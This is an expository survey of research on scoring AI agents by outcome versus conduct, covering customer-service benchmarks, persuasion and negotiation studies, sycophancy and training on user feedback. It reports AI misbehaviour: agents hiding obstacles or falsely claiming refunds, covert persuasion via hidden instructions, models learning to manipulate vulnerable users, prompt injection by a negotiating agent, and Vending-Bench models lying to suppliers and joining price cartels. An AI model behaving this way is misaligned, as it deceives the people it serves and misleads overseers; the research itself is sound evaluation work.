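Some newer tests still score only the final database. *When Interfaces Speak* (2026) introduces UI-TAU Bench, in which the agent writes a small web page where the customer enters information. The benchmark has 1,000 tasks in ten areas of business, and the agent passes if the database exactly matches the expected one. τ²-bench adds written statements that must also hold. *PolicyGuide* (2026) explains that it also adds telecom tasks in which the customer has to carry out some of the steps.

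Yu and colleagues built *CXBench* to score outcome and process separately. It has 120 tasks in banking, telecoms, insurance, healthcare, utilities and government benefits, and its process checks come largely from US regulations. For example, a bank may require a customer who reports an error by phone to confirm it in writing. The law then requires the bank to tell the customer so during the call and give an address. If two agents filed identical disputes but only one had told the customer about the written confirmation, only that agent would pass.

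Seven models produced 840 conversations. They reached the correct outcome in 69.3% of them and passed both checks in 13.8%, so 80% of the successes were corrupt. GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash tied on outcomes at 77.5%, but GLM-5.1 passed both checks in 21.7% of tasks and DeepSeek-V4-Flash in 13.3%. GPT-5.4 reached the correct outcome in only 64.2% of tasks but passed both checks in 20.8%. With 120 tasks per model, many of these differences could be due to chance. Only six of the 21 comparisons between models were statistically significant.

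A process score can also depend heavily on which checks it includes. In *CXBench*, the software normally submits a form once the customer has confirmed it. When GPT-5.4 had to submit forms itself, it passed both checks in only 0.8% of tasks. Yu and colleagues rescored the same conversations without the checks specific to direct submission, and the figure rose to 18.3%. Most of the drop from the normal setup therefore came from a few rules about who submits the form, so the 0.8% doesn't show that the model ignored nearly every regulation.

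The source of a required step also matters. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) describes a τ²-bench run that got full marks but scored 85 out of 100 with an auditing tool called AgentPex. One fault was that the agent didn't look up the reservation again after cancelling it, a step that came from a plan the tool had predicted. Skipping that lookup is a much smaller lapse than failing to get the customer's consent, but a gate that required both steps would treat the two lapses alike.

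Skipped steps seem to be the main problem. *MANTRA* (2026) found that 76% of compliance failures involved leaving out a required action, while doing things in the wrong order was less common. Agents tended to change a record without first making the lookups the manual required. In the τ²-bench settings, the forbidden tool they used most often was the one that transfers the customer to a human. An agent can also pass a test that checks only for forbidden changes by handing over every difficult request.

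### Obstacles the agent doesn't mention

An agent can also mislead someone by leaving out what went wrong. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November 2026, reports that the two new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than GPT-6 Astra did, but in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions, so the models can report obstacles but don't reliably do so unprompted. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a separate section on the problem, titled "Blocker Deception".

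The same thing happens in customer-service tests. In the conversation with the wrong departure time, the customer had asked for his refund on a travel certificate. The booking system rejected the certificate, and Kimi-K2-Thinking switched to his gift card without asking him. The judge caught this because the rules required the customer's consent for a payment.

Without such a rule, an agent could pass all six of the checks that Cao and colleagues use without telling the customer about an obstacle. Execution consistency catches an agent that says it has finished when it hasn't, but not one that accurately reports the three things it did and omits the fourth, which it couldn't do, because everything it says is true. Question fulfilment would catch the omission only if the customer asked about it. A seventh check could start from the log instead of the messages. A program would list every error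 the tools returned, and a judge would then check whether the agent told the customer about each one that affected the request.

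## Asking the other party: persuasion, satisfaction and fair treatment

The log of a conversation does not record whether the customer felt rushed or thought the agent understood her. Researchers can find out by asking her or by watching what she does next. They have scored persuasion, negotiation and emotional support in these ways.

When a model tries to change someone's opinion or get a donation, the new opinion or the donation is the outcome. If the other party reports that the model listened to her and treated her fairly, her report is evidence of how the model behaved. But her report can be wrong. For example, the deceived bicycle seller in version B might call the buyer fair.

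### Changed opinions and donations

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, each person rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed the position by text with a persuader, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers didn't tell them whether the persuader was a person or a model. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes.

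Opinions can change between two questionnaires without any persuasion, so a control group chatted with a model about something unrelated to politics. The persuasion score is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings, adjusted for where people started. The score applies only to a group of conversations, because if one person moves from 40 to 55, nobody can tell how much of that change the persuader caused. A bargain is easier to score because its price is enough to calculate a surplus share.

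| Persuader | Average shift in opinion (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI models | about 13 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, averaged eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Their coaching included practice against the AI that had beaten them. Of the people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to a model, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human persuader, depending on the group of persuaders.

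The models' advantage seems to come from how much they write. Their replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the models to human length and speed, the models did no better than the coached debaters. Across 13 groups of conversations, the average number of checkable claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. The average number of accurate claims explained less, 75%, so a developer who trained a model to raise its persuasion score could easily end up with one that makes more false claims.

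Listening well didn't seem to help the human persuaders. In 71% of their conversations, they reported relying more on stories, the other person's values, or open questions and reflective listening than on facts. Those conversations were no more persuasive than the ones that relied on facts. The opinion scores are therefore a poor way to tell whether a persuader was a good listener.

The fourth experiment measured donations instead of opinions. People received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21p compared with the control group, while canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years raised it by 7p. A donation is better evidence than a questionnaire because it costs the giver money, but £1 is a small amount and the result might not hold for larger ones.

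The scores also depend on when researchers measure again. Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed people again five to ten months after the conversations about policy. The models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. When people in the donation experiment received another £1 after about four and a half months, neither kind of persuader had a detectable effect on how much they gave. A campaign that starts months before an election would therefore need the later score, though a charity that wants one donation today could reasonably use the immediate one.

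### How well people judge the persuader

Hackenburg and colleagues also had people rate their conversation partners. In the donation experiment, people rated the model above the canvassers on all 14 questions about techniques that might encourage giving, and found it more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to. The researchers point out that such uniformly high ratings may partly reflect a general feeling that the partner had made a convincing case. This resembles the outcome bias that Baron and Hershey found, except that here the judge is the person the model persuaded.

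People were especially bad at judging honesty. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate correlated at only 0.05 with people's sense that their partner had "lied or made things up". Inaccurate claims were also linked as strongly as accurate ones to people's feeling that they had learned a lot. Few people can check dozens of claims about public policy in 14 minutes, so a questionnaire can't replace a fact-check of the conversation.

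People may even prefer a model that misleads them. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that was allowed to lie. The model argued either for or against the theory, and could substantially raise or lower people's belief in it. People who heard the case for the theory rated the model as more informative and collaborative, and reported more trust in AI, than those who heard the case against it. A satisfaction survey would therefore have favoured the model promoting conspiracies.

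When Costello and colleagues told the model to give only accurate information, it became far less effective at promoting the theories. This simple rule about conduct worked much better than the survey would have.

### Covert persuasion that barely changes opinions

In most persuasion experiments, researchers pay people to discuss a topic with a model that tries to change their minds. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when a model does this covertly during ordinary use. They built a general-purpose chatbot, which 3,160 American voters used for four weeks to become familiar with it, then for another eight weeks.

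During those eight weeks, one group's chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It was meant to do this only when the subject fitted naturally, such as in a conversation about jobs. Everyone else had an ordinary version. At the end, some of them had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

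| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in support for a payment of $1,500 a month (percentage points) | 1 | 21 |
| 95% confidence interval | −1.6 to 3.7 | 16.9 to 24.9 |
| Shift on a three-question scale (standard deviations) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Increase in ratings of "trying to persuade" (standard deviations) | 0.13 | 1.55 |
| Increase in ratings of bias (standard deviations) | 0.12 | 1.28 |

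The covert chatbot's conduct was more objectionable than the open one's, because it was steering people while appearing to be an ordinary assistant. People talking to the open chatbot could see that it was arguing with them and could discount what it said. Judging the two by their effect on opinion would make the covert one look close to harmless.

The covert effect was small partly because the chatbot had few chances to bring up basic income. It did so in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never saw a mention of it. Velez and colleagues had chosen the topic because it fits many everyday subjects, and after the first five weeks they added economic news and suggested conversation topics to create more openings. The mentions were also short, typically totalling 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. Even among people who did encounter the covert arguments,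 the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations, about a fifth of the open conversation's effect.

A low outcome score like this one is weak evidence about what would happen if the opportunities became more common or the instructions more forceful. The researchers also note that even an effect of this size could matter in a close election.

Participants with the covert version were slightly more inclined than the control group to think the chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them, by about 0.13 points on a five-point scale. They were also a little less willing to recommend it or continue using it, although they trusted it as much and used it as often. Participants knew they might encounter persuasive content, which could have made them more alert than ordinary users.

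This evidence is visible only in a large group. If the ratings are roughly normally distributed, a randomly chosen person from the covert group would rate "trying to persuade" higher than someone from the control group about 54% of the time. That is close to chance, so an investigator can learn almost nothing from one user's rating. Reading the hidden instructions would settle the question immediately. Velez and colleagues suggest that outside auditors, who can't see the instructions, could regularly send a chatbot the same prompts and check whether its answers have become more political.

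### What negotiators value besides the terms

Negotiation researchers developed the Subjective Value Inventory, a questionnaire that measures the other party's reaction. To create it, Curhan, Elfenbein and Xu (2006, *What do people value when they negotiate?*) first asked 103 students, members of the public and professional negotiators what had mattered to them in recent negotiations. Half of them didn't mention the tangible terms. Experts sorted the answers into four groups, and the final questionnaire has four questions on each.

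The seller in version B might answer like this just after the sale. He got $210 for a bicycle he would have sold for $200.

| Part of the inventory | Examples from the original answers | What the seller might report |
|---|---|---|
| Feelings about the result | "Winning", getting a refund for a faulty product | Slightly disappointed with the price |
| Feelings about oneself | Saving face, doing the right thing | Comfortable with how he handled it |
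| Feelings about the process | Being listened to | The buyer was polite and gave a reason for the offer |
| Feelings about the relationship | Trust, not damaging the relationship | Would happily sell to this buyer again |

If he later learned that there was no rival, all four ratings would probably fall, even though the conversation would be the same. Curhan and colleagues argue that the third part, feelings about the process, measures an outcome rather than the process, because those feelings remain after the negotiation and people value them for their own sake. Both uses make sense. A company that wants customers to feel respected can treat these ratings as a goal, but it still needs the transcript to know whether its agent told the truth.

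The researchers tested the inventory on 104 business students who negotiated the sale of recycling equipment and earned points for the terms. The correlation between the students' points and how successful they felt was only 0.25, so the points explained about 6% of the variation. The points had no significant correlation with the inventory's other three parts. Negotiators rarely learn the best deal the other side would have accepted, so they can't know how well they did. A counterpart's satisfaction is therefore poor evidence that they got a good price.

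Felt value predicted the students' later choices better than points did. Several weeks after the exercise, they said which of their former counterparts they wanted as a teammate in another negotiation that would count towards their grades. Students who had felt better about the exercise were keener to work with that counterpart again, whereas scoring more points had no such effect.

Good feelings about a negotiation can also lead to better economic results later. In *The objective value of subjective value*, Curhan, Elfenbein and Eisenkraft (2010) had people negotiate twice. Those who felt better about the first round got better economic results in the second, even after the researchers controlled for economic results in the first. Tests with a single encounter, like Microsoft's calendar task, can't measure this benefit.

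### Warmth, dominance and deals

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at MIT including Curhan, used felt value in a competition between AI negotiators. In the study, 278 people wrote instructions for agents, which then held 180,098 negotiations over things like the price of a chair, a rental contract and the terms of a job. GPT-4.5 scored each set of instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth (being friendly and understanding) and for dominance (being firm and pushing one's own interests), and an agent could score high on both. After each negotiation, the agents' counterparts rated felt value.

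Warm agents left their counterparts happier. They also got better results for themselves, but only when the researchers counted negotiations that ended without a deal.

| | All negotiations | Only those that ended in a deal |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth | More points, more value claimed, more joint value created | Fewer points, no clear effect on joint value |
| Dominance | More value claimed in price bargaining | More points and more value claimed |

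Warm agents did well overall because they reached more deals. Suppose a warm agent closes 90% of its negotiations and wins an average of 0.50 of the surplus in those deals, while a cold one closes 70% and wins 0.60. If a failed negotiation counts as zero, the warm agent averages 0.45 and the cold one 0.42. A benchmark that scored only completed deals would rank the cold agent higher.

Dominant agents won better terms in the deals they made, but they were more likely to end up without a deal. Vaccaro and colleagues also found that warm agents asked more questions, expressed more gratitude and used more positive language, all of which were associated with reaching a deal. Dominant agents had longer conversations, and longer conversations were more likely to end without a deal.

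None of this proves that adding warmth to an agent's instructions would improve its results, because the participants chose what to write, and those who wrote warm instructions may have been better at writing instructions in general. The balance of power may also matter. Curhan told Walsh, for *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, that a side with very poor alternatives may keep negotiating even when the other side treats it badly. In that situation, a cold agent could get both the deal and the better terms.

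One agent's results show why it helps to measure felt value separately. The agent used prompt injection, hiding commands in its messages to make the other model reveal private information. It was among the most successful at claiming value, but its counterparts gave it some of the lowest ratings for felt value. The low ratings are a useful warning, but the counterparts may have disliked the terms without recognising the trick.

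The counterparts in all these negotiations were models, so the feelings they reported were generated answers. In a separate check, Vaccaro and colleagues compared such ratings with people's and found a correlation of 0.576. They call this strong, but it means that the models' ratings account for only about a third of the variation in people's. That is probably enough to compare hundreds of agents over thousands of negotiations, but it is too little to determine whether a particular customer was satisfied.

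### Simulated users with changing moods

In *SOTOPIA* and the customer-service tests, models play the other party, but a program or a separate judge gives the score. In *Sentient Agent as a Judge* (2025), the simulated user also gives the score. The model playing the user, which need not be sentient despite the name, is given a personality, a goal and an emotional problem, and updates a number for the user's mood after every reply.

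In an invented example, a user whose father is ill starts with a mood score of 50. The tested model asks how she is coping, and her score rises to 60. It then gives her seven tips for carers when she only wanted to talk, and her score drops to 45. After the model apologises and asks about her father, her score ends at 65.

The final 65 is an outcome score because it represents the effect on the other person. The changes along the way are evidence about manner because they show which replies helped and which one hurt. An ordinary satisfaction survey would give only the final number. The simulation also makes it easy to put many models through the same situations, and the researchers compared 18 models.

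To validate the scores, the researchers compared them with the simulated users' inner thoughts and with evaluations of the dialogue, and they report strong agreement with both. Agreement with the inner thoughts is weak evidence, because the same simulation produces the thoughts and the score. If a model writes that a reply made the user feel ignored, it will also lower the user's mood. Agreement with evaluations of the dialogue is a better sign, but it doesn't show that a real person in the same situation would feel better or worse. Testing that would require real people to hold such conversations and rate their own moods, so that researchers could check whether simulated users rank the models in the same order.

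The paper's plans for future work include training models directly on the simulated user's feedback. The quality of the simulation would then matter much more. If the simulated user cheers up whenever a model agrees with her, the model can raise its score by agreeing with everything she says, including her plan to stop her father's treatment.

### When users approve of flattery

Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models to get positive feedback, such as a thumbs-up, from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users who were vulnerable to it. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify them and behaved properly with everyone else.

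Averages can hide this kind of targeting. Suppose 98 out of 100 users rate a model 4 out of 5 whatever it does, and the other two rate honest advice 2 and flattery 5. By flattering just those two, the model raises its average rating from 3.96 to 4.02, a change that would alarm nobody and might please a developer. An inspector who read the conversations of 20 randomly chosen users would have about a two-in-three chance of missing both vulnerable users.

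That experiment used simulated users, but something similar soon happened with real ones. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

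Before the update's release, OpenAI's automated evaluations, including those that tested behaviour, gave generally positive results. In trials with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers, who try out a model by talking to it, reported that its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update despite these reports and later called this the wrong decision.

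Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes OpenAI as admitting that it had no "deployment evaluations tracking sycophancy" and hadn't explicitly told its hands-on testers to look for it. The testers' comments were a process judgment, but a vague one. If a tester had repeatedly asked the model to assess an obviously bad business plan and counted how often it praised the plan, the company would have had a number to compare with the approval ratings.

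The update had also added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users as a training signal. OpenAI thought this had weakened the signal that previously kept sycophancy in check. In a statement reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. For example, a user who asks whether to quit her job may give a thumbs-up to an enthusiastic yes, but might rate the same answer very differently six months later.

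Waiting six months is impractical for most tests, but an evaluator can give people the missing information straight away. The bicycle seller could rate the buyer, see the other offers the buyer really had, and then rate the buyer again. The two ratings should be about the same in version A, but the second should be much lower in version B, where the size of the drop would measure how much the first rating depended on the lie.

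The same method could detect flattery. Suppose two flatmates arguing about the rent each ask a model who is right, and it sides with whoever is asking. Both might give it a thumbs-up. If the evaluator showed each flatmate the answer the other received before asking for a rating, probably neither would give it a thumbs-up.

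## Training models to reach the goal

A developer can use an outcome score to train a model as well as to test it. The model holds many conversations, and the developer keeps the ones with the best scores and trains the model to produce more like them. This training can go wrong in two ways.

The model may learn to fool the judge. Suppose a model judge reads bicycle negotiations and rates how well each buyer did. A buyer that pays $290 but ends by calling the price a fantastic bargain might get 9 out of 10. Models that learn flattery from users' approval fail in a similar way, with the user as the judge.

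Or the model may actually reach its goal, but by bad means. The buyer in version B pays only $210 because it made up a rival seller.

These failures need different checks. Comparing the price with the two limits would show that $290 was a poor deal, whatever the judge thought. The same comparison would confirm that $210 was a good deal, so a developer would have to read what the buyer said to find anything wrong. Of the two failures, only fooling the judge is reward hacking, which means raising a score without improving what it was meant to measure. The score in version B is accurate, but it doesn't measure honesty.

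### Learning from GPT-4's ratings

In *SOTOPIA-π*, Ruiyi Wang, Haofei Yu and colleagues (2024) trained a small model, Mistral-7B, on role-plays like those in *SOTOPIA*. GPT-4 wrote 100 new tasks for each round of training, and models acted out each task ten times. GPT-4 then rated how fully each character had reached its goal. The researchers trained on this rating because GPT-4 had agreed with people more closely on it than on any other.

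The training had two stages. In behaviour cloning, Mistral learned to imitate highly rated conversations between two copies of GPT-4. In self-reinforcement, it learned from the top 20% of its conversations with a copy of itself on each task.

For the test, each model had 28 conversations with GPT-3.5 on 14 hard tasks that it had not seen in training. GPT-4 and human annotators both rated goal completion from 0 to 10.

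| Model | GPT-4's rating | People's rating | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, untrained | 3.25 | 2.89 | 0.36 |
| After self-reinforcement only | 3.96 | 3.32 | 0.64 |
| After behaviour cloning only | 4.82 | 3.55 | 1.27 |
| After both stages | 5.71 | 4.29 | 1.42 |
| GPT-4 | 5.89 | 5.25 | 0.64 |

GPT-4 rated the fully trained model nearly as high as GPT-4 itself, but people rated it about a point lower than GPT-4. Training raised the model's score by 2.46 points in GPT-4's ratings and by 1.40 in people's, a little more than half as much. GPT-4's ratings also tracked people's less closely after training, with a correlation of 0.76 for the untrained model and 0.58 for the fully trained one.

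These numbers are rough because there were only 28 conversations per model. The gap people saw between the trained model and GPT-4 was not statistically significant (p = 0.21).

### How selection teaches the judge's mistakes

This can happen without the model intending to fool the judge, because choosing conversations by an imperfect rating favours those the judge overrated as well as those that really went well.

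In the original *SOTOPIA* study, GPT-4's goal ratings correlated with people's at 0.71. If we treat the human ratings as correct, about half of the variation in GPT-4's ratings reflects real differences (0.71² is roughly 0.5) and the rest is error. A conversation that GPT-4 rates 2 points above average is therefore about 1 point better on average. Random errors mostly cancel over many training examples, but if GPT-4 consistently overrates something, such as enthusiastic agreement, a model trained on its ratings will learn to produce more of it.

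It isn't clear what GPT-4 was overrating. Most of the difference between the judges appeared after behaviour cloning. After self-reinforcement alone, the difference was no larger than when GPT-4 was the model being scored. Mistral may have picked up GPT-4's way of talking without all of its skill, and GPT-4 as judge may have scored it higher for that style.

When GPT-4 was tested, people gave it 5.25 for reaching its goal and its GPT-3.5 counterpart 3.64. When the fully trained Mistral was tested, it got 4.29 and its counterpart got 5.55. Ruiyi Wang and colleagues take the counterpart's improvement as a sign that the two sides reached agreement more often. But the trained model seems to have done more for its counterpart than for itself, and a judge biased toward harmonious endings could easily overrate that.

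Whatever the cause, a developer who measured progress only with the judge used in training would have missed the problem. Newer judges probably make fewer mistakes that a model can learn to exploit, but it is still sensible to have people, or at least a different model, rate the final result.

### Training on goals can improve conduct

The same study suggests that training on outcomes need not make conduct worse. Human raters scored the fully trained model higher than the untrained one on relationships (1.27 versus −0.64), social rules (−0.46 versus −1.57) and believability (7.30 versus 5.25). All three improvements were statistically significant, while the gain in their ratings of goal completion just missed significance (p = 0.059).

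The untrained model was a poor conversationalist, and GPT-4 gave it polite examples to copy. Many of the goals, such as persuading a friend to join a trip, are also easier to reach by being pleasant.

In one scene, the model played a character who wanted to injure someone. With the untrained model, the character said it would go ahead in every conversation. With the fully trained model, it said so in 44% of them, the same as with GPT-4, which is odd for a model trained to reach its goals. After either stage of training alone, the figure stayed at 100% and the average number of toxic words rose from 3.6 to 5.5 or 7.5, depending on the stage. After both stages, the average fell to 0.9. Each figure comes from nine conversations in a single scene, so the pattern may not be reliable.

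### Competing for a simulated audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) looked for the other failure, in which a model reaches its goal by bad means. They trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. They instructed the models to stay faithful to the source. Each task involves writing a single message, which is simpler than holding a conversation.

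For each product, the model wrote two pitches. Twenty simulated customers then said what they thought of the pitches and chose one. GPT-4o mini played all the customers, using short biographies that included Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. The researchers compared two training methods:

- Rejection fine-tuning trains the model on the pitch that most customers preferred, along with the reasoning that the model wrote before it.
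- Text feedback does the same, but also trains the model to predict the customers' comments.

El and Zou describe text feedback as a process reward, because a comment can show which part of a pitch worked. But the comments are about what appealed to the customer, and neither method rewards the model for being honest.

To detect bad conduct, the researchers asked GPT-4o one question about each message. For sales, they asked whether the pitch involved an unfair or deceptive practice, and for disinformation, whether the message contained numbers that weren't in the source. In one example, an article about a bombing reported at least 78 deaths and the trained model's post said 80. In another, the trained model described a watch case as silicone. That may well be true, but the product description didn't mention the material.

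### What the headline figures compare

According to the paper's abstract, a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. A 4.9% gain in votes came with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist language. A 7.5% increase in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation and 16.3% more encouragement of harmful behaviour.

The success figures are percentage points above an even split, so a 6.3% increase in sales means customers chose the trained model's pitch over the untrained model's 56.3% of the time. The misconduct figures are relative changes, which can be large when the behaviour was rare to begin with.

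The pairs for sales and votes also mix results from different training runs. The 6.3% gain in sales comes from Llama with rejection fine-tuning, where deceptive marketing rose by 5.7%. The 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing comes from Llama with text feedback. The 4.9% gain in votes also comes from Llama with text feedback, but the two figures next to it come from Qwen with rejection fine-tuning, where votes rose by 2.4%. The table below groups the results by run, showing deceptive marketing for sales and disinformation for the other two tasks.

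| Task and model | Choices won against the untrained version | Flagged before | Flagged after | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 56.3% | 2.28% | 2.41% | +5.7% |
| Sales, Llama, text feedback | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% | +14.0% |
| Sales, Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 50.1% | 0.91% | 1.43% | +57.1% |
| Votes, Llama, text feedback | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% | +26.2% |
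| Votes, Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 52.4% | 5.70% | 6.97% | +22.3% |
| Engagement, Qwen, text feedback | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% | +188.6% |
| Engagement, Llama, text feedback | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% | −28.9% |

The 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing amounts to about three extra pitches per thousand. It is also not robust, because it comes entirely from one of GPT-4o's three checks of each set of pitches. In the other two checks, GPT-4o flagged 2.54% of pitches both before and after training.

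The result for Qwen's social media posts is much more reliable. The number of flagged posts rose from about 17 to about 49 out of 1,024, and the three checks gave nearly identical figures. But Llama's posts became more accurate, even though they also gained more engagement.

El and Zou repeated everything with a second simulated audience, defined only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Training again increased sales, votes and engagement. Deceptive marketing by Llama trained with text feedback rose from 2.44% to 3.58%. Every check after training was higher than every check before it, which makes this rise better evidence than the headline figure. Populist language also rose again for both models. On average, however, disinformation in campaign statements didn't change, and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly.

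The detector adds some uncertainty. Human labels matched GPT-4o's on 88 of 100 messages, but the sample was split evenly between positive and negative cases. When only 2% or 3% of pitches are deceptive, wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones would account for a large share of all flags, and a check of ten honest pitches is too small to rule out that error rate.

### Did the deception win the sales?

Training could have raised the success score just by teaching the models to write what GPT-4o mini, the judge, tends to choose. El and Zou tested this for one model by showing real people pairs of product descriptions. People preferred the description from Llama with text feedback in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%, almost exactly the simulated result. The sales gain therefore probably reflects descriptions that people find more appealing, though nobody in the test spent any money. There is no similar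 check for votes or engagement.

It is less certain that the misconduct produced the gain. Rejection fine-tuning increased Qwen's deceptive pitches by more than half but hardly changed its sales. Only 26 in a thousand of Llama's pitches were deceptive, so most of its extra sales must have come from honest ones. The training may have taught a more vivid style that wins customers and occasionally leads the model to invent a detail. Researchers could test this by deleting the invented details and seeing whether customers still prefer the same pitches.

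The simulated customers also had no way to discover a false claim or return the product. El and Zou note that real users can draw on outside knowledge and punish fabrication, which might reduce the problem. A score based on sales after returns would also penalise some false claims.

### More persuasive and less accurate

Research on political persuasion gives a better idea of how success relates to false statements, because it measures changes in real people's opinions. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 people in Britain discuss political issues with 19 models. They then checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models made, mostly using a model that could search the web. Its ratings correlated with those of professional fact-checkers at 0.84.

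The researchers tried two ways of making models more persuasive. One was to train them to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations. The other used a reward model, a separate model trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, the talking model drafted at least 12 replies and the reward model picked the one to send.

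| Change | Persuasion (points out of 100) | Share of claims that were accurate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating persuasive conversations | +0.26 (not significant) | +4.89 |
| Choosing replies with the reward model | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 compared with August 2024 | +3.50 | −12.53 |

The first two rows are averages for Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters. Choosing replies by their predicted effect made the models more persuasive but somewhat less accurate. With the reward model, the smaller Llama became about as persuasive as the 2024 version of GPT-4o. Imitation made the models more accurate but no more persuasive.

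The third row shows a much larger loss of accuracy, but it compares two versions of a commercial model whose training OpenAI hasn't described in detail. It isn't evidence that OpenAI trained GPT-4o to persuade people.

The loss of accuracy seems to come from making more claims. Instructing models to use facts and evidence was the most effective of eight persuasion strategies. Under that instruction, the March 2025 GPT-4o made over 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than ten otherwise, and the share that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. The researchers also estimated that combining the most persuasive choices of model, instructions and training would produce an average of 22.1 claims per conversation, 29.7% of them inaccurate. That is between six and seven inaccurate claims, compared with about one in an average conversation.

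But false claims didn't seem to persuade people any better than true ones. When Hackenburg and colleagues told the larger Llama to use made-up information, it made more inaccurate claims and was, if anything, slightly less persuasive. Across all conditions, the number of inaccurate claims didn't predict persuasion after controlling for the total number of claims.

If the falsehoods are a by-product, a developer could check each reply for accuracy before sending it and lose little persuasive power. That probably depends on the topic, since a model arguing for a tax policy has plenty of true facts to use and one arguing for a conspiracy theory doesn't. This fits the finding by Costello and colleagues that telling a model to be accurate made it far less effective at arguing for a conspiracy theory.

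### When points or profit are the only score

Before these experiments, researchers were already studying the conflict between winning and behaving well. In 2023, Alexander Pan and colleagues released the MACHIAVELLI benchmark, a set of 134 choose-your-own-adventure games. Agents earned points for reaching goals in the story, while labels on the scenes recorded harmful acts such as deception and seeking power. The researchers found some tension between earning points and behaving ethically, but they could steer agents towards less harmful behaviour while keeping them competent.

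Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a more recent test of the same kind, scores a model by its bank balance after a simulated year of running a vending machine. Because the score doesn't depend on a judge's opinion, a model can't raise it just by sounding successful. The simulation tests finished models rather than training them, so it can't show what training for profit would teach them.

Because models often misremember prices, Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it when it wrote, or if its private reasoning shows that it made the number up. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had really paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that these were what its previous distributor had charged.

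| Model | Average final balance | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it hadn't paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Invented suppliers' quotes, proposed or joined price cartels |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, hid duplicate shipments, refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers, refused refunds, rejected price-fixing about 30 times |

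GPT-6 Astra was both the most profitable model and the honest one, so lying isn't necessary for a high score. Earlier in 2026, though, Opus 4.6 set a record of $8,018 while deceiving suppliers and falsely telling a customer that it had processed a refund, according to *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems*. Opus 5 later set another record, which GPT-6 Astra beat by more than $4,000.

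Individual lies can still be profitable. Opus 5.5 was buying sodas for $1.35 each when it told a competing supplier that it paid $1.00, a price its own supplier had refused to give it. The competing supplier matched the $1.00 price. Comparing different models can't show how much money such lies add over a year, because the models also differ in how well they choose stock and set prices. Running the same model with and without a strict instruction to be truthful would give a better estimate.

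A model that recognises the simulation may also behave differently in it. *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), an article by the Chinese outlet 新智元, relays Andon Labs' report that Claude Fable 5.2 knew it was in a test and recalled details from the benchmark's paper. It thought a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap and suspected that the businesses it dealt with were fake. It placed small orders, bargained weakly and finished 12th. If a model thinks a supplier is fictional, its honesty or dishonesty towards that supplier is weak evidence of how it would treat a real one.

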